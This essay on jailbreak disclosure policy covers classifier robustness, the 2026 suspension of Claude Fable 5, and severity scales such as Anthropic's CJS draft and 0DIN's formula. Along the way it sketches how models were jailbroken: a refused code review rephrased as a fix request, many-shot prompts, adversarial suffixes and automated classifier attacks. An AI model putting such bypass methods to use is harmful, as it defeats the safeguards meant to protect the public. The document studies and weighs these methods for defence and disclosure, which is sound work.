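Getting past the classifiers may also make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. A block can therefore reduce harm even when attackers get past it, if it forces them to use methods that weaken the model. The gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that somebody could find a method that weakens it less.

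### Whether full robustness is possible

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that another decade of research will produce meaningful progress. They start with image recognition, where researchers have spent years on a deliberately simple problem without solving it. In that problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most a tiny fixed amount and succeeds if the system mislabels the picture.

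Jailbreaks are hard to fix because an attacker can type anything and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Developers cannot prove that a defence holds against unlimited possible attacks, and they struggle to search automatically for the worst attack without a precise measure of whether it succeeded. As a result, they train against the attacks they already know about.

One reply is that jailbreaks are in a sense an easier problem than attacks on image systems. An image system has to label cats, and only cats, as "cat", whereas a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everybody. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think developers have barely improved the worst case.

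The 2026 results fit that distinction fairly well. Jailbreaks became rarer and took many hours to find, but experts still broke one of the systems. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

Google said in SecurityWeek in 2025 that a reward programme is not "the right format" for content problems such as jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

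Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "fixing". Building a model that resists every jailbreak is a long-term project and may be impossible. Blocking one reported technique can be done much sooner. Anthropic needed 19 days for Fable 5, which is much closer to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view. Google has a fair argument against paying for every jailbreak as if it were a separate bug. Its argument for offering no proper channel for the most dangerous jailbreaks is weaker, because it could at least make them harder to use.

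### What a 99% block rate means

Suppose a company retrains its classifier and now blocks 99% of attempts to use a reported technique. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To bring that below 10%, the company would have to block about 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so an attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than if they were. If one of 100 versions of a prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the block rate is again 99%. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries each version once is certain to succeed and can then reuse or share the working version. Attackers also learn from refusals. That may be partly why nobody beat Anthropic's public challenge for five days and then four people did in two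 days, although Anthropic had also added prize money on the third day.

An attacker may need more than one answer to do harm. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If there are ten steps and the attacker needs detailed answers about all of them, the chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This again assumes that the chances are independent. They aren't with a universal jailbreak, because whatever gets the first answer will probably get the rest. Companies therefore have good reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

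Account bans slow an attacker by limiting the number of attempts each account can make. Say the company bans an account after five blocked attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Each account then gives the attacker about a 5% chance, so success takes about 20 accounts on average. If it takes a day to get each replacement account past the identity checks, the search lasts nearly three weeks, when it might have taken an afternoon without bans.

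Clymer and colleagues propose measuring bans in roughly this way. Testers keep their accounts, but each time the developer would have banned a tester, it adds hours to that tester's recorded time. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer can then estimate how many people would be willing to spend that long.

The protection disappears once somebody publishes a working version, because the next attacker does not need 20 accounts. An attacker might also practise on a similar model on a private machine, where nobody counts the failures.

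### Who supplies the fix

In the most demanding version of the norm, the person who reports a bypass is also asked to propose a remedy, but this is not yet an established norm. Piao and colleagues found that only three of 264 companies ask researchers to recommend mitigations, one of them requesting "appropriate and valid recommendations". All three were among the nine companies with the most detailed AI rules. OpenAI's exception for flaws with "actionable, discrete remediation steps" doesn't specify whether the reporter has to write the steps or they only have to exist.

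The obvious objection to requiring a fix with each report is that outsiders cannot see inside a closed model, retrain it or measure how many honest requests a change would block. Google warns in its own policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", so it would be unreasonable to expect someone with only chat access to do better. If companies required a fix, people who found a dangerous jailbreak but couldn't fix it would keep quiet or post it online. Companies could lose the most useful reports this way, since a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix is more worrying than one with an easy fix.

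A reporter who has no fix can still help the company make one. A set of working prompts, with their success rates, lets the company test a new classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, and took them only from people whose prompts had never been used in training. Variants of the attack also help. A company can generate close imitations itself, as the rapid-response work showed, so the most valuable variants from an outsider are probably those that automated generation would miss. Legitimate requests that resemble the attack would be just as useful, because they show whether the company has blocked too much.

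A diagnosis can be more useful than a large collection of prompts. During the prototype test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error had an ordinary fix, and training a classifier on the prompts would have left it in place. An outsider could not have seen the code, but could have noticed that forbidden text kept arriving just before the answer was cut off.

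So companies have good reason to invite this kind of help, and perhaps to pay extra for it, but not to require it, because a report containing only a working jailbreak already provides the one example that rapid response needs.

### When the company has done enough

A reporter can agree to stay quiet until the company has a fix, which leaves the remedy to people who can build one. But it is hard to know when they have. A company might say it is finished when the reported prompt stops working, when close variants stop working, or when the whole class of attacks stops working. Most people would count only the last as a fix, and if Rando and colleagues are right, a company may never be able to show that it has stopped the whole class.

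They also point out that developers often change closed models without announcing it. A reporter whose prompt suddenly fails may not know whether the company has responded to the report, the company has changed something unrelated, or the model refused by chance. For a jailbreak that works one time in a hundred, ruling out chance could take about 300 tries, as many as the company's own checkers would need, and someone who sends that many forbidden prompts may well get banned.

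It would be more sensible for the company and the reporter to agree on a test when the report is submitted. The test could specify a set of prompts and unseen variants, an attack success rate that counts as low enough, and a limit on extra refusals. Without that limit, a company could pass by making the model refuse everything on the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed, so a company that never meets its target could not keep them silent indefinitely.

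The norm can also mean that whoever publishes an attack should publish a defence with it. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it described two weaknesses in its earlier classifiers together with the design that addressed them. It was well placed to do so because it controlled the product. Peng and colleagues released their defences and the attacks they had tested them on, and other developers can use both. But a published defence does not protect the users of a closed model until the model's developer adopts it, and even then it may not work for long. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke one leading defence within hours of its release. Publishing an attack with a defence that fails so quickly is in effect the same as publishing the attack alone.

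### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the company still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model does not, because it has published the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download a copy, run it privately and alter it. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall existing copies, and someone who wants harmful answers will keep the old one.

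Most of the responses above stop working when people can run their own copies of the model. There is no account to ban, and users can leave out the classifier. Peng and colleagues tested their method on two open-weight models, but they put a classifier in front of each, as a company hosting the model would, so their results don't apply to private copies.

The remaining option is to build the safeguard into the weights before release. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, on the theory that no jailbreak can extract information the model does not contain, and to make models harder to retrain. Rando and colleagues are sceptical of both. Researchers have found that knowledge can survive in the weights even when the model no longer produces it, and they have broken many of the proposed defences against retraining. Anyone who has the weights can in principle edit them, so a defence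 can only try to keep the edits from achieving anything useful. Removing knowledge also makes the model less useful to honest users, because knowledge about biological weapons overlaps with virology.

An attacker who can retrain an open model does not need a jailbreak, so publishing one adds less danger than it would for a closed model. It still adds some, because pasting a prompt takes much less skill than retraining. The jailbreak may also work on closed models, which would give the reporter a separate reason to withhold the details.

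Publishing a prompt injection with a defence does more good, because the people at risk usually run the model themselves and can add the defence even though the developer cannot update their copies.

Waiting to publish a jailbreak gives the developer time to improve its next release and hosting companies time to add classifiers. Both benefits justify a limited delay, but a reporter who promised to wait until every copy of the model was safe could never publish.

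## How severe a bypass is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

How long a finder should stay quiet and how fast a company should act depend on how much harm the bypass could do. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic judged one jailbreak so differently that a leading model went offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks so that companies and governments could discuss their disagreements in the same terms.

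### From release to suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop the public from using that ability.

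People claimed to have beaten Fable 5's safeguards almost at once. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that tests models by attacking them, wrote on X on release day that his colleagues had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, their jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes AISI as reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5, using disguised characters and fictional framing among other methods. Anthropic disputed that anyone had seriously damaged the safeguards. At the end of June it still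 held that every jailbreak reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE cites. Anthropic has not said in either of its main statements on the affair whether Amazon told it before telling officials.

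Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 pm. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

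The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with the new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the return came with conditions, including that Anthropic coordinate future launches with the government.

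### Two readings of the Amazon report

Anthropic based its defence on tests of weaker models. It gave them the tasks in Amazon's report, and many found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that nobody proposed to withdraw, suspending Fable 5 protected very few people.

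Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report to appraise it for Anthropic, and says the company is not paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted some, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. It refused, but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris considers this "the model working as intended". People who maintain software have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing bugs.

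A script that tests a patch often attempts the attack and checks that it fails. The same script may succeed against a system without the patch. That is probably how Moussouris could call the output defensive when Jassy, according to the Journal, had told officials that it was "information that could be used in cyberattacks". Anthropic's rules do not entirely resolve this. A list of cyber activities that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return classifies repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and developing exploits as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block.

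The directive gave no details of the security concern, so any reconstruction of the officials' case relies on news reports and posts on X. Their worry is still understandable. Fable 5 is very capable at hacking, and if someone can get past its safeguards by rewording a request, the same might work for worse requests. AISI's results also suggested this. On this view, the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found matter less than the fact that it did roughly what it had just refused to do.

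Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer that worry. The researchers used known and planted flaws, and the weaker models' success shows that these flaws were easy to find. A better test would try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", so it may have run such a test, but it has not described one.

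Several facts remain in dispute. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, says that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei declined. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. These accounts could both be true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model over evidence he considered too weak, but they give different impressions of who was unreasonable.

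Anthropic's account also grew less reassuring. On 12 June the company described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It also said on 12 June that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's post three days earlier about malicious responses, unless Anthropic had not seen AISI's results or did not think them harmful.

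Observers disagreed about the government's motives too. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision in March to label it a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its products like munitions. An Axios report quoted by Willison blamed personality clashes, and one of its sources suggested the models might return once everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". If that source was right, an agreed severity score might not have changed the outcome much.

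The dispute shows a problem with counting every bypass as a failure. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked but harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but it also gives people more ways to jailbreak the model into doing something harmless. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks and counts Amazon's technique among them. It considers narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, more serious, and universal ones the most serious. If governments withdraw models over minor jailbreaks, a developer could protect itself by narrowing the margin and refusing fewer requests, which the officials presumably did not want.

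### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft works

Companies and governments need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot expect to eliminate them. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. A government that allowed only models with no jailbreaks would have to ban every model.

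Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the beginning of July. It had worked on the draft with Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up significantly |
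| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

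The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4, comparing what the jailbreak provides with what an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack tools and other available models. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace in order to pick out the three.

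If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is or how many people know it. A zero on another axis does not stop the scoring. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but the assessor still adds up the other scores.

Capability gain is about hacking skill, and depends partly on whether a jailbreak's output helps experts or only novices. Ease of weaponization measures how much prompting work someone who already has the technique must do to turn it into an attack. A jailbreak could produce output useful to a professional hacker but need hours of prompting each time, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

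The assessor then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials (CJS-0).

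The assessor may raise this first level but never lower it. They may raise it if a particular output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if the developer won't have a mitigation soon, or if someone could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed findings to do more damage.

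Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how it responds. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. This is the only firm promise about timing, and it covers only extremely severe cases, while finders will mostly want to know what happens with less severe jailbreaks.

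The zero rule makes the first axis much more important than the others. A technique that is public, works on the first try and covers many kinds of attack would score more than half of the possible total with a capability gain of 1, but would be merely informational with a gain of 0. Amazon's technique is close to the line between 0 and 1. It rates CJS-0 if other models can already do everything it unlocked, but if an assessor thought that Fable 5 saved an attacker even a little effort, the other three scores would count as well. The scale would therefore have narrowed the argument of June 2026 to whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, but would not have ended it.

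### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in widely used logging software.

Suppose first that somebody had jailbroken such a model in December 2021, before anyone else knew of the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain is large. Breadth is 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, and higher if it also finds serious flaws in other programs. Ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting the attacker needs. Discoverability is 0 if the finder reports the technique in confidence, and the maximum if the finder posts it online.

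The first total could therefore be modest for a narrow technique known to one trusted person, even though Log4Shell put a huge number of computers at risk. The assessor would almost certainly raise the level, since Anthropic gives new, critical flaws in common software as a reason to do so, and Log4Shell was one. Without that discretion, the scale could badly underrate the example Anthropic chose to explain it.

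Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model did the same thing as before, but the rating changed because attackers now have better tools.

That is a sensible way to judge the output, but it doesn't measure the technique well. A researcher who wants to show that a jailbreak works without creating a new danger will naturally test it on an old flaw, as Amazon's researchers partly did. An assessor who looked only at that demonstration would score it zero and might miss that the same technique also finds new flaws. Careful researchers would then get lower ratings than reckless ones. To avoid this, the company could privately test the reported technique on harder problems before scoring it.

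### What publication does to the score

The finder can directly influence the rating through the discoverability axis. A technique can score 0 on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, then get the maximum score once it is public. Unless the jailbreak provides no capability gain, publication raises the total by up to the axis's full value and may move the jailbreak to a higher level, even though the technique and the model have not changed.

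This matches Schneier's view that a software flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it. It also supports part of the disclosure norm. Posting a dangerous jailbreak before the company has a mitigation raises its severity rating on the company's own scale, which reporting it privately avoids while the company works on a fix.

A lower rating may also mean slower work. If a company deals with the highest ratings first, a confidential report can wait behind a less capable jailbreak that somebody has posted on X. The finder could move the report up the queue by publishing it, so finders would be worse off for reporting confidentially, which the company wants to encourage. Finders already have some reason to be suspicious of developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards,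 and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

A reporter's silence is also weak evidence that nobody else knows the technique. The draft gives the top score to a technique that is very easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but the same technique can be both. If a researcher stumbles on a jailbreak in ten minutes, other people probably have too, so a promise of confidentiality should count for little. Companies could address both problems by giving each report two ratings, one for now and one for the day after publication. The second would be the better guide to how quickly to build a mitigation, because the first stays accurate only while nobody else finds or leaks the technique.

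Publishing a jailbreak makes no difference on this scale if the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic itself revealed the gist of the technique in its statement of 12 June, which was to have the model read a codebase and fix any flaws. Willison had read the statement by 9:01 pm and could still use Fable 5 for almost another hour, so the bypass was briefly public while it was unfixed and the model was still available. Moussouris's fuller account followed within days, long before the new classifier was in use. If Anthropic was right about the capability gain, these disclosures made no difference, and suspending the model had removed most of the remaining risk in any case.

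Before deciding what to publish, a finder can make a similar check by giving the same task to weaker models without a bypass. If those models complete it easily, the result itself is probably not very dangerous. But the check covers only the tasks the finder tried, and the technique may still work on harder ones.

### Who grades, and against what

Under the draft, the company whose model has failed can also decide how serious the failure is. Anthropic had a lot at stake in that decision in June 2026, because its newest products were offline and it had just filed confidentially to go public. Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement with software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring systems, as some do, and wants a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, to run the scale. OWASP is already developing a broader one called AIVSS. The newsletter's author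 is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not end it.

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Moussouris, who was given the Amazon report by Anthropic, reached a similar view of it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and does not establish how severe Amazon's technique was.

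FAR.AI then tested four companies' models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Cost is a useful measure because an outsider can estimate it without the company's agreement. It covers only part of what CJS is meant to measure, since a cheap jailbreak may give an attacker access to very little.

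A jailbreak's rating also falls as other models improve, even if the developer does nothing, because the jailbreak then gives an attacker less of an advantage. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little when attackers can turn to another, but it is less suitable for measuring the danger to the public. If five companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each jailbreak might give attackers only slightly more help than the previous model did, while they end up with far more help than they had at the start.

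The draft is also unclear on whether a jailbroken competitor counts towards the baseline. In defending Fable 5, Anthropic compared it with models that found the flaws without any bypass. An assessor who included jailbroken models would have to add whatever an attacker can get from Grok or Gemini for $300 to the baseline. One company's weak safeguards would then lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at all the others. To keep ratings comparable, an assessor should at least record the date and the models used for comparison, and rate the jailbreak again when the comparison is out of date.

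Resilient Cyber uses the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws, to raise a different problem. US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score for years. The government has since replaced that approach with a decision framework called SSVC, because a CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attack. CJS has a similar gap, because its four axes do not include what the model has access to. The same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

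The axes also leave out whether attackers are actually using a technique. Discoverability is only an estimate of how easily they could obtain it. Anthropic may be able to check for actual use, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It could search those records for a reported technique and tell the finder whether anyone else had used it.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose a definition that suits it, but the companies would still be writing the rules for judging their own products.

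### Severity outside cyber

CJS covers only cyberattacks, and other scales measure different things. Microsoft's ratings for attacks on AI products come from ordinary software security. They can distinguish an email theft that needs a click from one that doesn't. Microsoft doesn't rate harmful content, so a rude joke and instructions for a weapon both go unrated.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, does score jailbreaks across subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for a score from 0 to 10:

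Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT reflects how well the technique transfers between subjects, and FD reflects how fully the model produces the prohibited content. All four run from 0 to 1.

Under 0DIN's formula, a jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on one of ten models and one of five vendors, scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. The same jailbreak would score 10 if it worked on all ten models. CJS has no axis for how many models a jailbreak works on, although a technique that works on every company's models is harder to deal with, since each of them needs its own mitigation. But 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers could already do or how many people know the technique, so publishing a jailbreak doesn't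 change its score.

0DIN also has the closest thing to a public scoring method for biology. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN expanded its automatic scoring modules in March 2026 to cover chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each module scores an answer from 0 to 100 based on how much prohibited content it contains. This is quick and consistent, but it is a crude measure of danger, because a long answer copied from a textbook might score high without helping anyone.

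In their classifier tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for a high-risk jailbreak by breadth and quality, which resemble the first two axes of CJS. The threshold does not account for whether the answers would take someone beyond what is already available, which is the hardest thing to establish in biology. A security researcher can test an exploit by running it against a test machine, but nobody can responsibly check a recipe for a pathogen that way, so assessors have to rely on expert opinion and indirect experiments.

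The rule that a single-target technique scores 0 for breadth would also work badly for biology. A software company can often patch one vulnerability before it causes much harm, but a single answer about a pathogen might contribute to an outbreak that no patch could stop. A biology scale would need to give more weight to the worst single answer and less to the number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks.

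## How much of an attack to publish, and when

A finder who decides to publish still has to choose how much to reveal. Announcing only that a jailbreak exists has very different risks and benefits from releasing a program that lets anybody use it.

### Levels of detail

Take again the pupil who tricks a tutoring assistant into giving full answers instead of hints. Somebody writing about the flaw could reveal any of the following:

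| Level | In the tutoring example |
|---|---|
| Existence | Pupils can get full answers |
| Affected systems | It works on this assistant and one rival product |
| Class of technique | The pupil wraps the question in a story |
| Full method | Which stories work, how to build them and how often they succeed |
| Working prompts or code | Text that another pupil can paste in |
| Automated tool | A program that writes a suitable story for any question |
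| Output | The answers the assistant gave |

The attack gets easier to repeat with each level of disclosure, from its existence to an automated tool. The risk of publishing the model's output depends instead on what the output contains. A leaked homework answer proves that the attack worked without helping anyone repeat it, but a detailed answer about a nerve agent could do harm even if nobody learned how the finder got it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) printed shortened transcripts in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests of four companies' models, and gave the affected companies the complete ones.

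The levels also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of ability the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends this zone to people with little skill, while an original insight mainly helps experts, who can write the code themselves.

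### What four publications revealed

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published almost every detail of their attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had automated the search for strings of characters that make a model comply when a user adds them to a request. The search used open-weight models, whose internal workings it could read, but the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The team told the companies before publishing the method, the code and some of the strings. They limited only the model output they showed, choosing examples vague enough to do little harm.

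The companies knew about the attack before publication but did not have a fix by then. Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried one of the strings on ChatGPT on 27 July, and it worked. Zou and colleagues expected the companies to block the exact strings eventually, but doubted that anyone could remove the underlying weakness.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. Anthropic published the full method, although its public summary shows only a shortened example. Before publishing, it gave the details in confidence to academics and competitors and put some mitigations in place. Training the model to refuse such prompts only meant that an attacker needed more invented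 conversations. Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents an automated attack on classifiers that learns only from whether the classifier blocks each attempt. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and against the classifier that checks requests to GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, and both developed mitigations. AISI then published the general approach and the results, but withheld some details of the algorithm, the attack strings and the code.

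The fourth case concerns flaws that AI models found in cryptography, about which the companies involved revealed very little. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and urged everyone to move to these standards. The companies had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose.

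Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The different treatment makes sense, because criminals have nothing to break into if nobody relies on the scheme yet.

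### The case for withholding details

The argument for keeping the details private has four premises:

1. Attackers would not soon find the technique by themselves.
2. The details would give them real help.
3. They would use that help before companies could fix the flaw.
4. Finders can give defenders what they need in private.

Studies of ordinary software give the first premise some support. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of about 200 undisclosed exploits and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated 15% to 20% from public records of flaws in browsers and other software. On either estimate, a secret software flaw will probably stay secret for a year.

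Jailbreaks may be much easier to rediscover. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 simple building blocks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of these take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. The team then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

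| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Keeping one more jailbreak for Grok secret would protect very few people, because about one in sixteen random combinations already works. An attacker who tried the same 1,500 combinations on Fable 5 or Sol would have found no universal jailbreak. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the best-defended models, because their jailbreaks are rare. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, so some of these jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than the counts suggest.

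The cryptography findings also count against the first premise, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". But few attackers have models as strong as the unreleased ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against looking only at the most capable attackers when judging whether secrecy is futile, since a government agency may well rediscover a technique that an angry teenager never would.

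They also reject the argument that publishing does no harm because another researcher would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, everything would be published. They say researchers should instead ask what rule the whole field should follow. This weakens one argument for publishing, but not the one that Zou and colleagues and Anthropic both made, that attackers would find the technique themselves.

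How much the details help someone copy an attack depends on the technique. AISI says that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's attack, even with AISI's help. In that case, withholding the code made the attack harder to copy. Withholding a prompt for many-shot jailbreaking would achieve much less, since anyone who understands the idea can write one.

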